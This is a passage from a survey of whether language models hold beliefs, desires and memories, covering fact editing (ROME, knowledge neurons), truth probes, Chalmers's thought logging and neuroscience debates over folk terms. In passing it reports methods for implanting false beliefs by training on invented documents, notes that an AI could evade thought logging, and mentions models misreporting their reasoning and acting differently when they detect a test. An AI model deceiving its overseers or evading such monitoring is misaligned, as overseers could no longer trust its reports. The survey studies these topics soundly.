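The new matrix maps the key for the Eiffel Tower to (1, 4), which is Rome, and still maps the key for Big Ben to London. If we had left out C, the value for Big Ben would have become (0, 2.5), which matches none of the three cities. A real module handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so some interference is unavoidable.

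In their own example, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that its output placed the Space Needle in Paris. They took the key from the model's activations at the end of the name, averaged across different texts placed before it. They found the value by searching for numbers that made "Paris" the likely answer without changing how the model continued "Space Needle is a".

They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased questions. For similar subjects that the edit was not meant to affect, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described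 another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before.

These results support the claim that stored facts are separate in the sense that they can be changed one at a time. They also fit Egan's reply, because a ROME edit generally changes every number in the matrix slightly. A fact can therefore be edited separately even though no weights belong to it alone.

### Editing a fact does not show where it was

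Meng and colleagues took their success as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They traced each fact and edited it at several layers. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

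The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. In the tracing results, many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range normally edited, yet ROME still changed them. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last.

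Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, to see whether these depended more on where the fact was. Tracing still accounted for at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that, because information accumulates across layers, a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still think tracing is useful for showing which activations carry a fact while the model computes an answer, but they consider the best place to change that answer a separate question.

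The mathematics of ROME supports the same conclusion. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, explains that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory of keys and values. An experimenter can therefore write a new association into a matrix whether or not the network was using that matrix to store the old one. Although a successful edit is good evidence that the model's answers can change one at a time, it is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact as a separate item there. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models may differ.

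### Edits that do not carry over

Someone who comes to believe that Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also conclude that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes this example from a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues. In that evaluation, editing methods succeeded on about 90 per cent of paraphrases but only about 50 per cent of questions that required this kind of inference.

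Niu and colleagues added two harder tests. After a ROME edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when it continued a sentence beginning with "Rome", it called the city the capital of Italy. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

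These failures are stronger evidence against the claim about content than against the claim about separateness. If a state changes the answer for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain", it is hard to say that its content is "lawyers treat toothaches". The state looks more like a link between particular words. A person might miss the connection with "odontalgia" because they don't know the word, but nearly everyone knows that tooth pain is toothache. Folk psychology allows that people sometimes fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues say that Henry may believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still look for them in the bedroom. But he would not normally lose that belief because someone rephrased the question.

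The edit's failure to behave like a belief does not show that the original fact was just as shallow. The model may have learned about Ottawa from thousands of texts that connect it with Canada in many ways, and the edit interferes with only one route to the answer.

Edits can also change beliefs that they should not. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, studied models with about 100 million weights. They changed one answer at a time and graphed which other answers changed with it. Changing "A viper is a vertebrate" should affect "A viper has a brain" but not "A viper is venomous". The graphs contained many nonsensical connections, and a few beliefs affected a large share of all the others. This weakens the claim that beliefs are stored separately, at least for small models edited with those methods. The results also became much worse after several edits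 in a row, which matters because people acquire beliefs one after another.

### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues went further in 2022, reporting that a model holds a fact such as the capital of Canada in two to five neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons' activations to zero made the right answer less likely and had little effect on other answers. If this were generally true, facts would have their own parts in the network, contrary to what Ramsey and colleagues saw in Network A.

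Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Suppressing it also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. They could thus localize grammar about as easily as facts, and in the same layers.

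Suppressing the neuron also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. This suggests that the neuron tracks which words usually appear together and not just the grammatical rule. The effect was also small, as suppressing the neurons changed whether the model chose the right form in at most 5.2 per cent of test cases. For facts, the success rate in earlier tests ranged from under 2 to about 48 per cent, depending on the model and the data. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward modules store patterns in how tokens are expressed and that these patterns are not knowledge.

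People know grammar too, so finding grammar in the same place as the facts does not by itself show that the facts aren't knowledge. The weak effects are better evidence, because if suppressing a handful of neurons usually leaves the answer unchanged, most of what determines the answer must be elsewhere. The plural neuron does count against one feature of Network A, that no single hidden unit has a meaning a person could state. But "plural" is a property, not a proposition, so a neuron for it does not amount to a separately stored belief.

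### Facts implanted by training

Later work found direct editing less reliable than first reported. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual tests with tests closer to real use, and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. On one set of questions, the success rate of ROME fell from 0.955 in the usual tests to 0.585 in the more realistic ones. The rate for another method, MEND, fell from 0.942 to 0.333. Some of the evidence that facts can be changed one at a time therefore came from lenient testing, although more than half of ROME's edits still worked in the more realistic tests.

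Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether a model treats an implanted fact as it treats what it learned in ordinary training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, usually one at a time, such as that cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- instructions in the prompt that told the model the fact was true;
- AlphaEdit, a recent method that edits weights directly;
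- further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted.

Their tests went well beyond paraphrases. For instance, they asked the model to write the program for a smart oven, or to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

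AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact or one of its consequences but not a coherent whole. Prompting affected the model's answers to indirect questions, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. After training on documents, the model's answers usually reflected the false fact, even in distantly related calculations, and the model defended it in debate. Measurements with internal probes partly agreed with these results. The comparison isn't quite even, because AlphaEdit accepts only single-sentence changes, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into sentences. They also used another model to judge the answers and left out those it labelled ambiguous.

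The false facts that contradicted basic science remained fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the claim as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. A person who learns a rule for an exam without accepting it might do the same. The question "Does the model believe it?" has no simple answer here, although one can say fairly exactly when the implanted fact affects the output.

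As of October 2025, the method that changed the weights most precisely produced something unlike a belief, while broad retraining produced something more like one. This partly supports Ramsey and colleagues. Critics had complained that Ramsey's network would need massive retraining to learn one new proposition, whereas one can simply tell Henry where the keys are. Slocum and colleagues also had to stop their model from bringing up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions, which they did by putting a marker at the start of each invented document and mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages. With these precautions, they could add a false belief that shaped the right calculations, which is more separateness than anyone could find by comparing Networks A and B.

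None of these experiments settles a case like Clouseau's. The bakery estimates show that an implanted fact can affect a model's answers, but not which of two sufficient beliefs the model used. Removing the belief about the hotel would not settle this, because the belief about the train could still lead to the same conclusion. An experimenter would have to leave both beliefs in place and disturb the activations that carry one of them during a single inference, much as causal tracing does with a single fact. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was meaningless to ask which belief was used in a network like theirs. In a transformer, the question is clear enough to test, although the answer might be that both beliefs contributed by different amounts.

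## Testing networks for belief and desire

A researcher who knows which concepts are active in a network may still not know what it represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers (2025) uses this example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that researchers need to identify whole propositions and the network's attitude to each one. Suppose a system for assessing loans represents the statement that members of a certain group are often refused. Whether it treats this as a fact about banks or as a goal matters a great deal.

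David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, calls this kind of research propositional interpretability. He offers it as a reason to keep terms like "belief" and "desire", though he expects researchers to refine them.

### Thought logging

The long-term aim is a program that reads another system's computations and keeps a running list of its attitudes. Chalmers calls this thought logging. For a system that plays chess, part of the log might look like this:

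| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win the game |
| Judgement, credence 0.8 | Moving my queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | Queen to f8 |

A list of a network's beliefs and desires could include its credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea of such a list goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how one could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Researchers have nearly all such facts about a network. But no list could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or the Moon is square, and so on without end. The list would have to include only judgements that are active or important.

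Chalmers reviews four methods and finds that each supplies only part of what a log needs. Causal tracing, which the GPT experiments used to look for stored facts, deals with one proposition at a time, and the researcher has to choose it beforehand. Ordinary probes have the same limitation. Feng and colleagues partly overcame it in 2024 by training one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to match names with countries. They could then assemble statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". With 100 names and 50 countries, this covers 5,000 possible statements without a separate probe for each.

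Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of propositions in advance. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million entries to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 entries were active at a time, and Claude itself judged that just under half of all the entries had a meaning people could recognize. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and just over half of London's boroughs had their own entries. A researcher could log such concepts as they become active, but having "Australia" and "hot" active together is not the same as judging that Australia is hot. It is also unclear what some entries are. One that is active when the model flatters people might be a concept of flattery, a goal of flattering, or just something that accompanies the behaviour.

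The fourth method is to read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. These are already in sentences and may mention goals. But they leave a lot out, and Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that the steps often give false reasons for the answer.

Chalmers would also like a log to record which attitudes are reasons for others. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that language models, if they think at all, move from one thought to the next only by association, as a person might go from "salt" to "pepper", and never by inference. If they are right, a completely accurate log could still contain no reasons.

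Chalmers thinks that thought logging will take decades. The methods apply mainly to belief-like states, and there is no agreed theory of what makes an internal state a belief with a particular content. Most theories appeal to the information the state carries, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers also concedes that a sophisticated AI system could evade such a log.

Chalmers agrees with Paul and Patricia Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. In response, he defines "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. This lets researchers study goals and models of the world without first deciding whether AI systems have minds. But since even a thermostat has these attitudes, finding that a language model has them too is little help in deciding whether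 it believes things as people do. Chalmers treats that as a separate question, and he suspects that it is partly verbal because "belief" covers several notions. His defence of the old words is therefore a proposal to explicate them and, in places, to split them.

### Representations without settled beliefs

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from the conditions that philosophers have placed on representing the world. They argue that language models meet five of them:

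- Their activations carry information about the world. Researchers can read the location of a city from what Llama-2 computes for its name.
- These activations affect the output, as when changing a network's record of an Othello board changes the moves it predicts.
- The models reason in some familiar ways. When GPT-4 judged whether an object counted as a mop, it gave more weight to the object's shape and how someone used it than to why someone had made it, as people do.
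- Relations among their representations match relations in the world. After seeing numerical colour codes for shades of red only, GPT-3 could work out the codes for blue.
- Training selected the representations because they reduced errors, much as evolution selects useful traits.

The list gives good reason to think that something in these models stands for things outside them. But Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. Since beliefs also have to work together with desires, the published 2026 version of their paper leaves open whether language models have either.

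Their main doubt is whether models have stable beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which is odd if both answers express the same belief. They consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs, so different answers in separate conversations don't show that any one agent is inconsistent. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

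The first reply keeps the word "belief" but makes beliefs last no longer than a conversation, and it does not explain answers that change within one. The second is easier to test because, if it is right, the internal state should stay the same while the answers change. Chalmers makes the more modest claim that a model has no stable belief on questions where its answer depends on the wording. This still allows for beliefs on the many questions that models answer consistently.

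### Defending everyday talk

Goedecke, who defends describing AI systems in everyday mental terms, points out that nobody can define "chair" so that it covers every chair and nothing else. People who reject "belief" for AI because the word is vague therefore ask more of it than of most words. He does require that a pattern researchers find inside a model change the model's behavior when they strengthen or weaken it. This is a sensible minimum, but many things that nobody would call a belief would also meet it.

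*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no mental states. In one, critics say that models that fail when someone slightly changes a problem have probably memorized the answers, like a student who does well on her own tutor's tests and fails everyone else's. In an old riddle, for example, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the boy's surgeon says "that boy is my son". Models answer that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some still say so when the riddle is changed so that the mother died.

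Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although Noah built the Ark. Other failures have little to do with reasoning. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as the three pieces "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. An isolated failure therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. This seems right, but the reply is weaker against the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein, which is not limited to trick questions.

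The other argument is that a model only predicts the next word, so there is no need to mention beliefs. But predicting the word after "Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates is" requires solving a small problem in logic, and the training does not determine how the network solves it. An explanation in terms of matrices also need not rule out one in terms of beliefs, just as explaining people in terms of neurons does not rule out explaining them in terms of beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument is stronger against reports of conscious experience, because a model could produce these just by learning how people describe their experiences.

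The paper concludes that people may attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as those words don't imply much and nobody finds a good reason to stop. That rule is reasonable for conversation, but laboratory research needs a measurement, not just the lack of a decisive objection. The paper also describes why any measurement would be difficult. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against something they believe. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, networks probably have no beliefs, but if it only accompanies beliefs in humans, a network could have beliefs without it.

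### Four conditions for a belief

In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed conditions that leave out such human details. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarize them. An internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four standards:

- **Accuracy.** The state marks statements as true when they are true, at least on subjects where one would expect the system to be right.
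- **Coherence.** The states fit together, so the system does not mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state does this on many different subjects.
- **Use.** The system uses the state to produce its output.

Early evidence for belief held up poorly in later tests. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements. The classifier could separate the two groups, but its training statements were all affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that it failed on statements containing a negation, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Friedman and Duede count this as a failure of accuracy. It also bears on coherence, because a system that tracks truth should label a statement and its negation oppositely.

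The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 did better, since it carried over from statements comparing numbers to statements about Spanish translations. This is good evidence of accuracy and uniformity, at least for short, uncontroversial sentences. In 2025, Bao and colleagues tested whether truth directions still work for negations and other logical transformations of statements. Friedman and Duede cite both studies as a sign that researchers can overcome many of the early problems.

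The evidence is mixed on whether models use the truth direction. Steering with it changed LLaMA-2's answers, but so did steering with a direction that was poor at separating true statements from false ones. Goldstein and Levinstein require more specifically that a model mark statements as true or false and use those marks to generate its output. They consider the evidence for this disputed.

Coherence needs its own test, because even an accurate probe can fail it. Suppose a probe is right about 95 per cent of statements, and its errors on a statement and on its negation are independent. In 9.5 per cent of such pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), it will be right about one statement and wrong about the other, so it will mark both true or both false. A person who contradicted herself that often on simple facts would seem confused. But the errors might come from the probe rather than the network, so a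 low coherence score would not settle whether the network has beliefs.

The four conditions are useful because two researchers who disagree about the word "belief" can still agree on which conditions a network meets. But the conditions include no threshold for how well a network must meet each one, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider the present evidence inconclusive.

### One truth direction or two

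In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler propose an explanation for the trouble with negation. They argue that language models represent truth along two directions. One is a general truth direction that carries over to new statements and subjects. The other is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

A toy network with two activations shows how a probe could fail. The third column gives scores from a probe trained only on the two affirmative statements, and the last column gives scores from one trained on all four. As in the earlier toy example, each probe's direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. A score above zero counts as true.

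| Statement | Activation | Affirmative only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe learns the direction (2, 4). It relies mostly on the second number, which separates the affirmative statements more widely, so it misclassifies both negated statements. A probe trained on all four statements learns the direction (2, 0), which ignores the second number and classifies every statement correctly. The second number also carries information about truth, because it is positive whenever the statement would be true without the word "not". Real activations are much less tidy, and a real probe may not misclassify every negated statement.

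Friedman and Duede take the two directions as a reason to doubt that models have beliefs like ours. They say it would be strange for a person to have a whole system for tracking truth that the person never used or used only in a few cases. But finding a second direction does not show that the network rarely uses it. Steering experiments could test how often it does. Nobody knows how human brains handle "not" either, so the comparison with people is hard.

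This case has more in common with the splitting of heat and temperature. It is clearly not elimination, because the general direction still does what researchers wanted a truth direction to do. For affirmative statements, the values along the two truth directions rise and fall together, so a researcher who studied only those statements would have no reason to distinguish the directions. Negated statements reveal the difference, as melting ice did for heat and temperature. The parallel is incomplete because physicists needed both heat and temperature to state their laws, and nobody has comparable laws about the two truth directions.

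The notion that researchers split was also a technical one of their own, the truth direction, which was only a few years old. Finding a second direction leaves the everyday concept of belief as it was, because people never supposed that a belief had to be a single direction in a space of activations. If researchers now reserve the name "truth direction" for the general direction, this is explication in Carnap's sense. The narrower notion keeps the clear cases and is more fruitful, because it applies to statements that the probe has never seen.

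### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede's main objection would remain even if a probe met all four conditions. A person can accept a statement, that is, act on it for some purpose, without believing it. A climber may think an old rope will probably hold, but treat it as unsafe when her life depends on it. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed this distinction in 1992. Belief depends on the evidence and should not change with the stakes, but people may vary what they accept according to the stakes and the task.

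Friedman and Duede point out that states of acceptance could meet the same conditions. Such states guide what a system does, occur on many subjects, and have to fit together to some extent. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false can only show whether an activation resembles those of the true statements. To find out whether the climber believes that the rope is unsafe, one would have to give her new evidence about the rope, or change what depends on it, and watch what she does. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by studying how a model behaves when they vary its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation.

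One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues. The experimenters asked a model for its opinion, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave it a related choice, such as ordering disposable or reusable cutlery. The model then took part in a debate, faced an attempt to persuade it, or read and did research on the subject. When the experimenters repeated the question and the choice, both the stated opinions and the choices had shifted significantly. Friedman and Duede observe that one can report this result without claiming that the model believes anything.

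They therefore object to the method more than to the word. They say they do not want to stop people from attributing beliefs to language models, and they expect useful results from work on the insides of networks. Their own proposal mostly sets aside the question of whether models have mental states. They could not easily reject the concept of belief altogether, since their argument depends on the difference between believing and accepting. An eliminativist thinks that neither exists, and so could not object that a probe fails to tell them apart.

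A defender of probes can answer that researchers could use them in varied contexts too. An experimenter could give a model a statement about a rope, then change either the evidence or the stakes, and record the probe's score each time. A belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing the right set of examples would be a research task in itself, but the experiment could still be done.

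Existing results suggest that probes can help. In an experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues, models trained to adopt a historical figure's worldview defended false claims about as often as a misaligned model did, but their internal truth scores rose less than the misaligned model's. This suggests that they were closer to playing a part or, in Bratman's terms, to accepting the claims without believing them. The comparison is rough, but this is the sort of distinction that Friedman and Duede say probes are too coarse to make.

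Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. The shift that Geng and colleagues measured could mean that the debate persuaded the model, or that the model went along with the conversation. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misreport how they reached an answer and might behave differently when they detect a test. They also mention a theory that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. If so, a change from one context to another does not by itself show that a system merely accepts what it says.

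Slocum and colleagues trained a false law of gravity into a model, which then relied on the law in one kind of task and rejected it in another. Comparing its behaviour across tasks revealed this inconsistency, which no single probe reading would have shown. The most convincing evidence for a belief would be an internal state that responds to evidence, stays the same when the stakes or the role change, and affects the output in each case. So far, no published test appears to have checked for all of these together.

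### Desires and intentions

Probes for desire are harder to train than probes for belief. Researchers train truth probes on labelled examples, and they can label a statement such as "Paris is in France" by looking it up. They have no comparable source of labels for what a network wants. Chalmers gives this lack of labels as one reason why probes do not easily extend from beliefs to goals.

Philosophers also disagree about what a desire requires. In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini proposed that a desire must have a content and effects, and that the system must tend to act in ways that would bring the content about if its beliefs were true. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that language models do have desires, list eight features and require only that a system have enough of them. These include taking pleasure in seeming to get what one wants and paying attention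 to information that bears on it. A program that works steadily towards a goal could meet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions without feeling any pleasure. If such programs prove common, researchers will have a good reason to split "desire" into the part that guides action and the part that involves feeling.

Most of the evidence is about behaviour. In 2024 Mei and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. The older version tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the second role. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats such adjustments as a sign that models can plan around other players. They could also be further examples of instability, since a finished game shouldn't normally change what someone wants from the next one.

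Coding agents, language models that write and test software over many steps, are a stronger case. They divide a large task into smaller ones, often write down a plan, and try something else when a step fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that a certain file contains the error. Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations, because the goal comes from the user's instructions and a new session usually starts without memory of the last. The first reservation seems weaker, because employees also get many of their goals from other people and still want to achieve them.

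Intentions are easier to look for inside a network, because an intention concerns something the system has yet to do. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined whether certain internal states of language models qualify as intentions. Some of these states represent words that the model will not produce until at least ten tokens later. In one example, a model writing a rhyming couplet has apparently settled on "hat" as the last word, but "cat", the rhyme it did not choose, still influences the line. Williams counts this against calling the state an intention in the human sense, because people who commit to a plan normally stop considering the alternatives.

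Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another possible. Someone walking to a restaurant that may be full might choose a street with a second restaurant on it. A poet who has decided on "hat" might likewise write the line so that "cat" would still fit.

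## Memory: one word for several mechanisms

"Memory" is as much a folk concept as "belief", and neuroscientists disagree about whether it explains anything even in the brain. Yet few people object when an engineer says that a network has a memory, since every trained network stores information.

### Buzsáki's complaint about neuroscience

György Buzsáki (2020) argues in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* that neuroscientists took many of their terms from folk psychology and use them both to name what needs explaining and to explain it. People say "we have memory because we remember" but also "we remember because we have memory". Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, wrote the essay in 2001. A journal rejected it, and he published the same text nearly two decades later.

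He criticizes a common kind of experiment in which a researcher picks a word such as "greediness", designs a task for it and looks for brain areas whose activity changes during the task. If three areas respond, another laboratory may object that the task measured selfishness or meanness instead. The recordings can't show which is right because nobody agreed beforehand on what "greediness" meant.

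Buzsáki's main example is theta, a rhythm produced by the hippocampus, deep in the brain. His teacher Endre Grastyán, who studied cats, connected theta with the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, connected it with voluntary movement. Buzsáki tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were not moving, but critics always replied that the animals were planning to move. Nobody could explain how neurons produce planning, so the argument stalled. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, neuroscientists still had not agreed on a word for the behaviour that accompanies theta.

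Buzsáki wants researchers to build a new vocabulary from brain mechanisms. He suggests recording many neurons at once and predicting when one of them fires, first from the animal's behaviour and then from the other neurons. The difference in accuracy shows how much the behavioural description leaves out. For example, the animal's position should predict the firing of a group of neurons well if they track only position, but the difference will be larger if smells also affect them.

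David Poeppel and Federico Adolfi agree in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (2020) that much of this research is bad, but they don't blame the vocabulary. They point out that scientists refine everyday concepts as they study them. For example, researchers who study how people understand speech have divided speech into units such as syllables and the smaller features that distinguish sounds. They based these units on comparisons between languages, on how children learn and on the effects of brain injury, and then found brain activity that corresponds to some of them.

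Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone could work out what a mechanism does without a psychological idea of what to look for. Barn owls can locate a sound in complete darkness. In one part of the owl's brain, signals arrive through fibres of different lengths and therefore with different delays. Someone trying to explain how owls locate sounds has a reason to measure these delays, but it is hard to see why anyone else would. Similarly, someone could know every circuit in a computer chip, or every number in a neural network, without knowing what the chip or network is for.

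Buzsáki answered in a 2020 conversation with Poeppel, which the podcast Brain Inspired re-released as *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026). He said he never expected cognitive terms to emerge from the brain by themselves, and that every investigator starts with preconceived ideas. He claimed that when psychological terms and brain mechanisms conflict, the mechanisms should decide. Poeppel replied that psychological evidence should count equally. Their disagreement here is much smaller than the two essays suggest, and it allows researchers to start with an everyday word and change it later.

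Inventing new words does not remove the problem, because even experts' terms, such as "caloric", can contain assumptions that nobody has tested. Researchers gave the name "place cells" to neurons that fire more when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. The firing is an observation, but the name suggests that the brain contains a map of space, which Bernard (2020), in *Calling Names*, regards as still a hypothesis. He also criticizes Buzsáki's own word "oscillation", because an oscillation needs a central value to vary around, and one is difficult to find in unfiltered recordings.

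### How psychologists divided memory

In the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers thought memory was spread widely over the brain. *A little history goes a long way* traces this view partly to Karl Lashley, whose work suggested that the amount of damage to the cortex mattered more than its location. Henry Molaison, a patient researchers knew as H.M., helped change their minds.

Molaison had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. When Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, the operation relieved the seizures but left him unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still keep information in mind for about 30 seconds.

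The psychologist Brenda Milner then asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching in a mirror, with his arm hidden from direct view. He got better over three days, although each day he did not remember having seen the task before. If learning the skill and recalling the sessions depended on one ability called memory, he should have lost both.

*Learning to remember*, a review of research on memory in infants, explains that psychologists did not draw this conclusion at once because they regarded motor memory as a special and less cognitive case. They changed their view after finding that amnesic patients kept many other skills too. *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Dementia* describes an influential scheme in which Larry Squire separated explicit memory, which people can consciously recall, from implicit memory, which shows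 only in what they do. Skills belong to procedural memory, a kind of implicit memory. Earlier, in 1972, Endel Tulving had distinguished episodic memory, for particular events, from semantic memory, for general knowledge.

The division resembles the one between heat and temperature, because in both cases investigators found that one thing could change while the other did not. But the evidence about memory is less clear-cut. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the drawing task, so he was using factual knowledge even though he later forgot it. His improvement shows that he could learn a skill without remembering the practice, but it does not show that the skill required no factual knowledge. *Memory, modelling and Marr* reports that early attempts to reproduce his amnesia in monkeys and rats were largely unsuccessful.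 *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* argues that the boundaries between memory and other mental abilities are blurred.

Both sides of the neuroscientists' dispute can cite this history. Damage to the brain revealed a distinction that everyday talk had missed, as Buzsáki would expect. But Milner needed a psychological test to find out which abilities were separate, and she chose it with an everyday idea of remembering in mind.

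### Redrawing the list of mental functions

Other mental terms may need similar treatment. Dewhurst's *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* reviews a debate that began in 2005, when Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that each mental function should ideally correspond to one brain structure, and each structure to one function. The usual terms for mental functions don't match brain structures this way. One area in the left half of the brain is active when people read words, categorize animals, or process information from sight or touch. Price and Friston suggested calling its function "sensorimotor integration". Critics answered that this label is too broad to explain anything.

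In 2010 Lenartowicz and colleagues compared the results of many brain-imaging studies to see which of five terms had a distinctive pattern of activity. Response selection had one, and the data on task switching were unclear. The researchers could not clearly distinguish working memory (holding information in mind for a task), response inhibition and cognitive control from one another. They suggested that these three might be a single function, though they warned that their data were noisy. If they are right, working memory, which psychologists separated from the rest of memory, may belong with abilities not usually called memory.

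Michael Anderson proposes to stop looking for a single function for each brain area. He instead describes each area by a profile of how much it contributes to many kinds of task, such as vision, motor learning or holding back a response. Such a profile may predict the area's activity better than any one-word label, but it corresponds to no concept in folk psychology.

Joe Dewhurst does not think this threatens the everyday words. In his view, folk psychology describes what whole persons do and neuroscience the mechanisms inside them, so the two can use different categories without contradicting each other. It can be true that a woman remembers her brother's birthday whichever parts of her brain are involved. Similarly, one can say that an assistant program remembers a user's name if it greets her by name when she returns. This defence does not extend to engineers who call a component "the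 memory", because they are describing a mechanism.

### Four kinds of memory in a language model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define memory as a persistent state that training or use writes into a system, that the system can later address, and that reliably affects its output. This covers at least four different things:

| Kind | What writes it | What reads it | How long it lasts | How it fails |
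|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training or a direct edit | Every calculation the model does | Until someone changes the model | Outdated facts, poor recall of rare ones, private text repeated word for word |
| Text in the context window | The user, the model and other software | Attention, by way of keys and values | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | The model overlooks material in the middle of long texts |
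| Keys and values | The model, as it processes each token | Attention | Usually one session, or until software discards them | They take up more space as the text grows, and discarding some can lose needed details |
| External files | The model or other software | A search program, or the model through a tool | Across sessions, until someone deletes them | The search misses the right record or returns irrelevant and conflicting ones |

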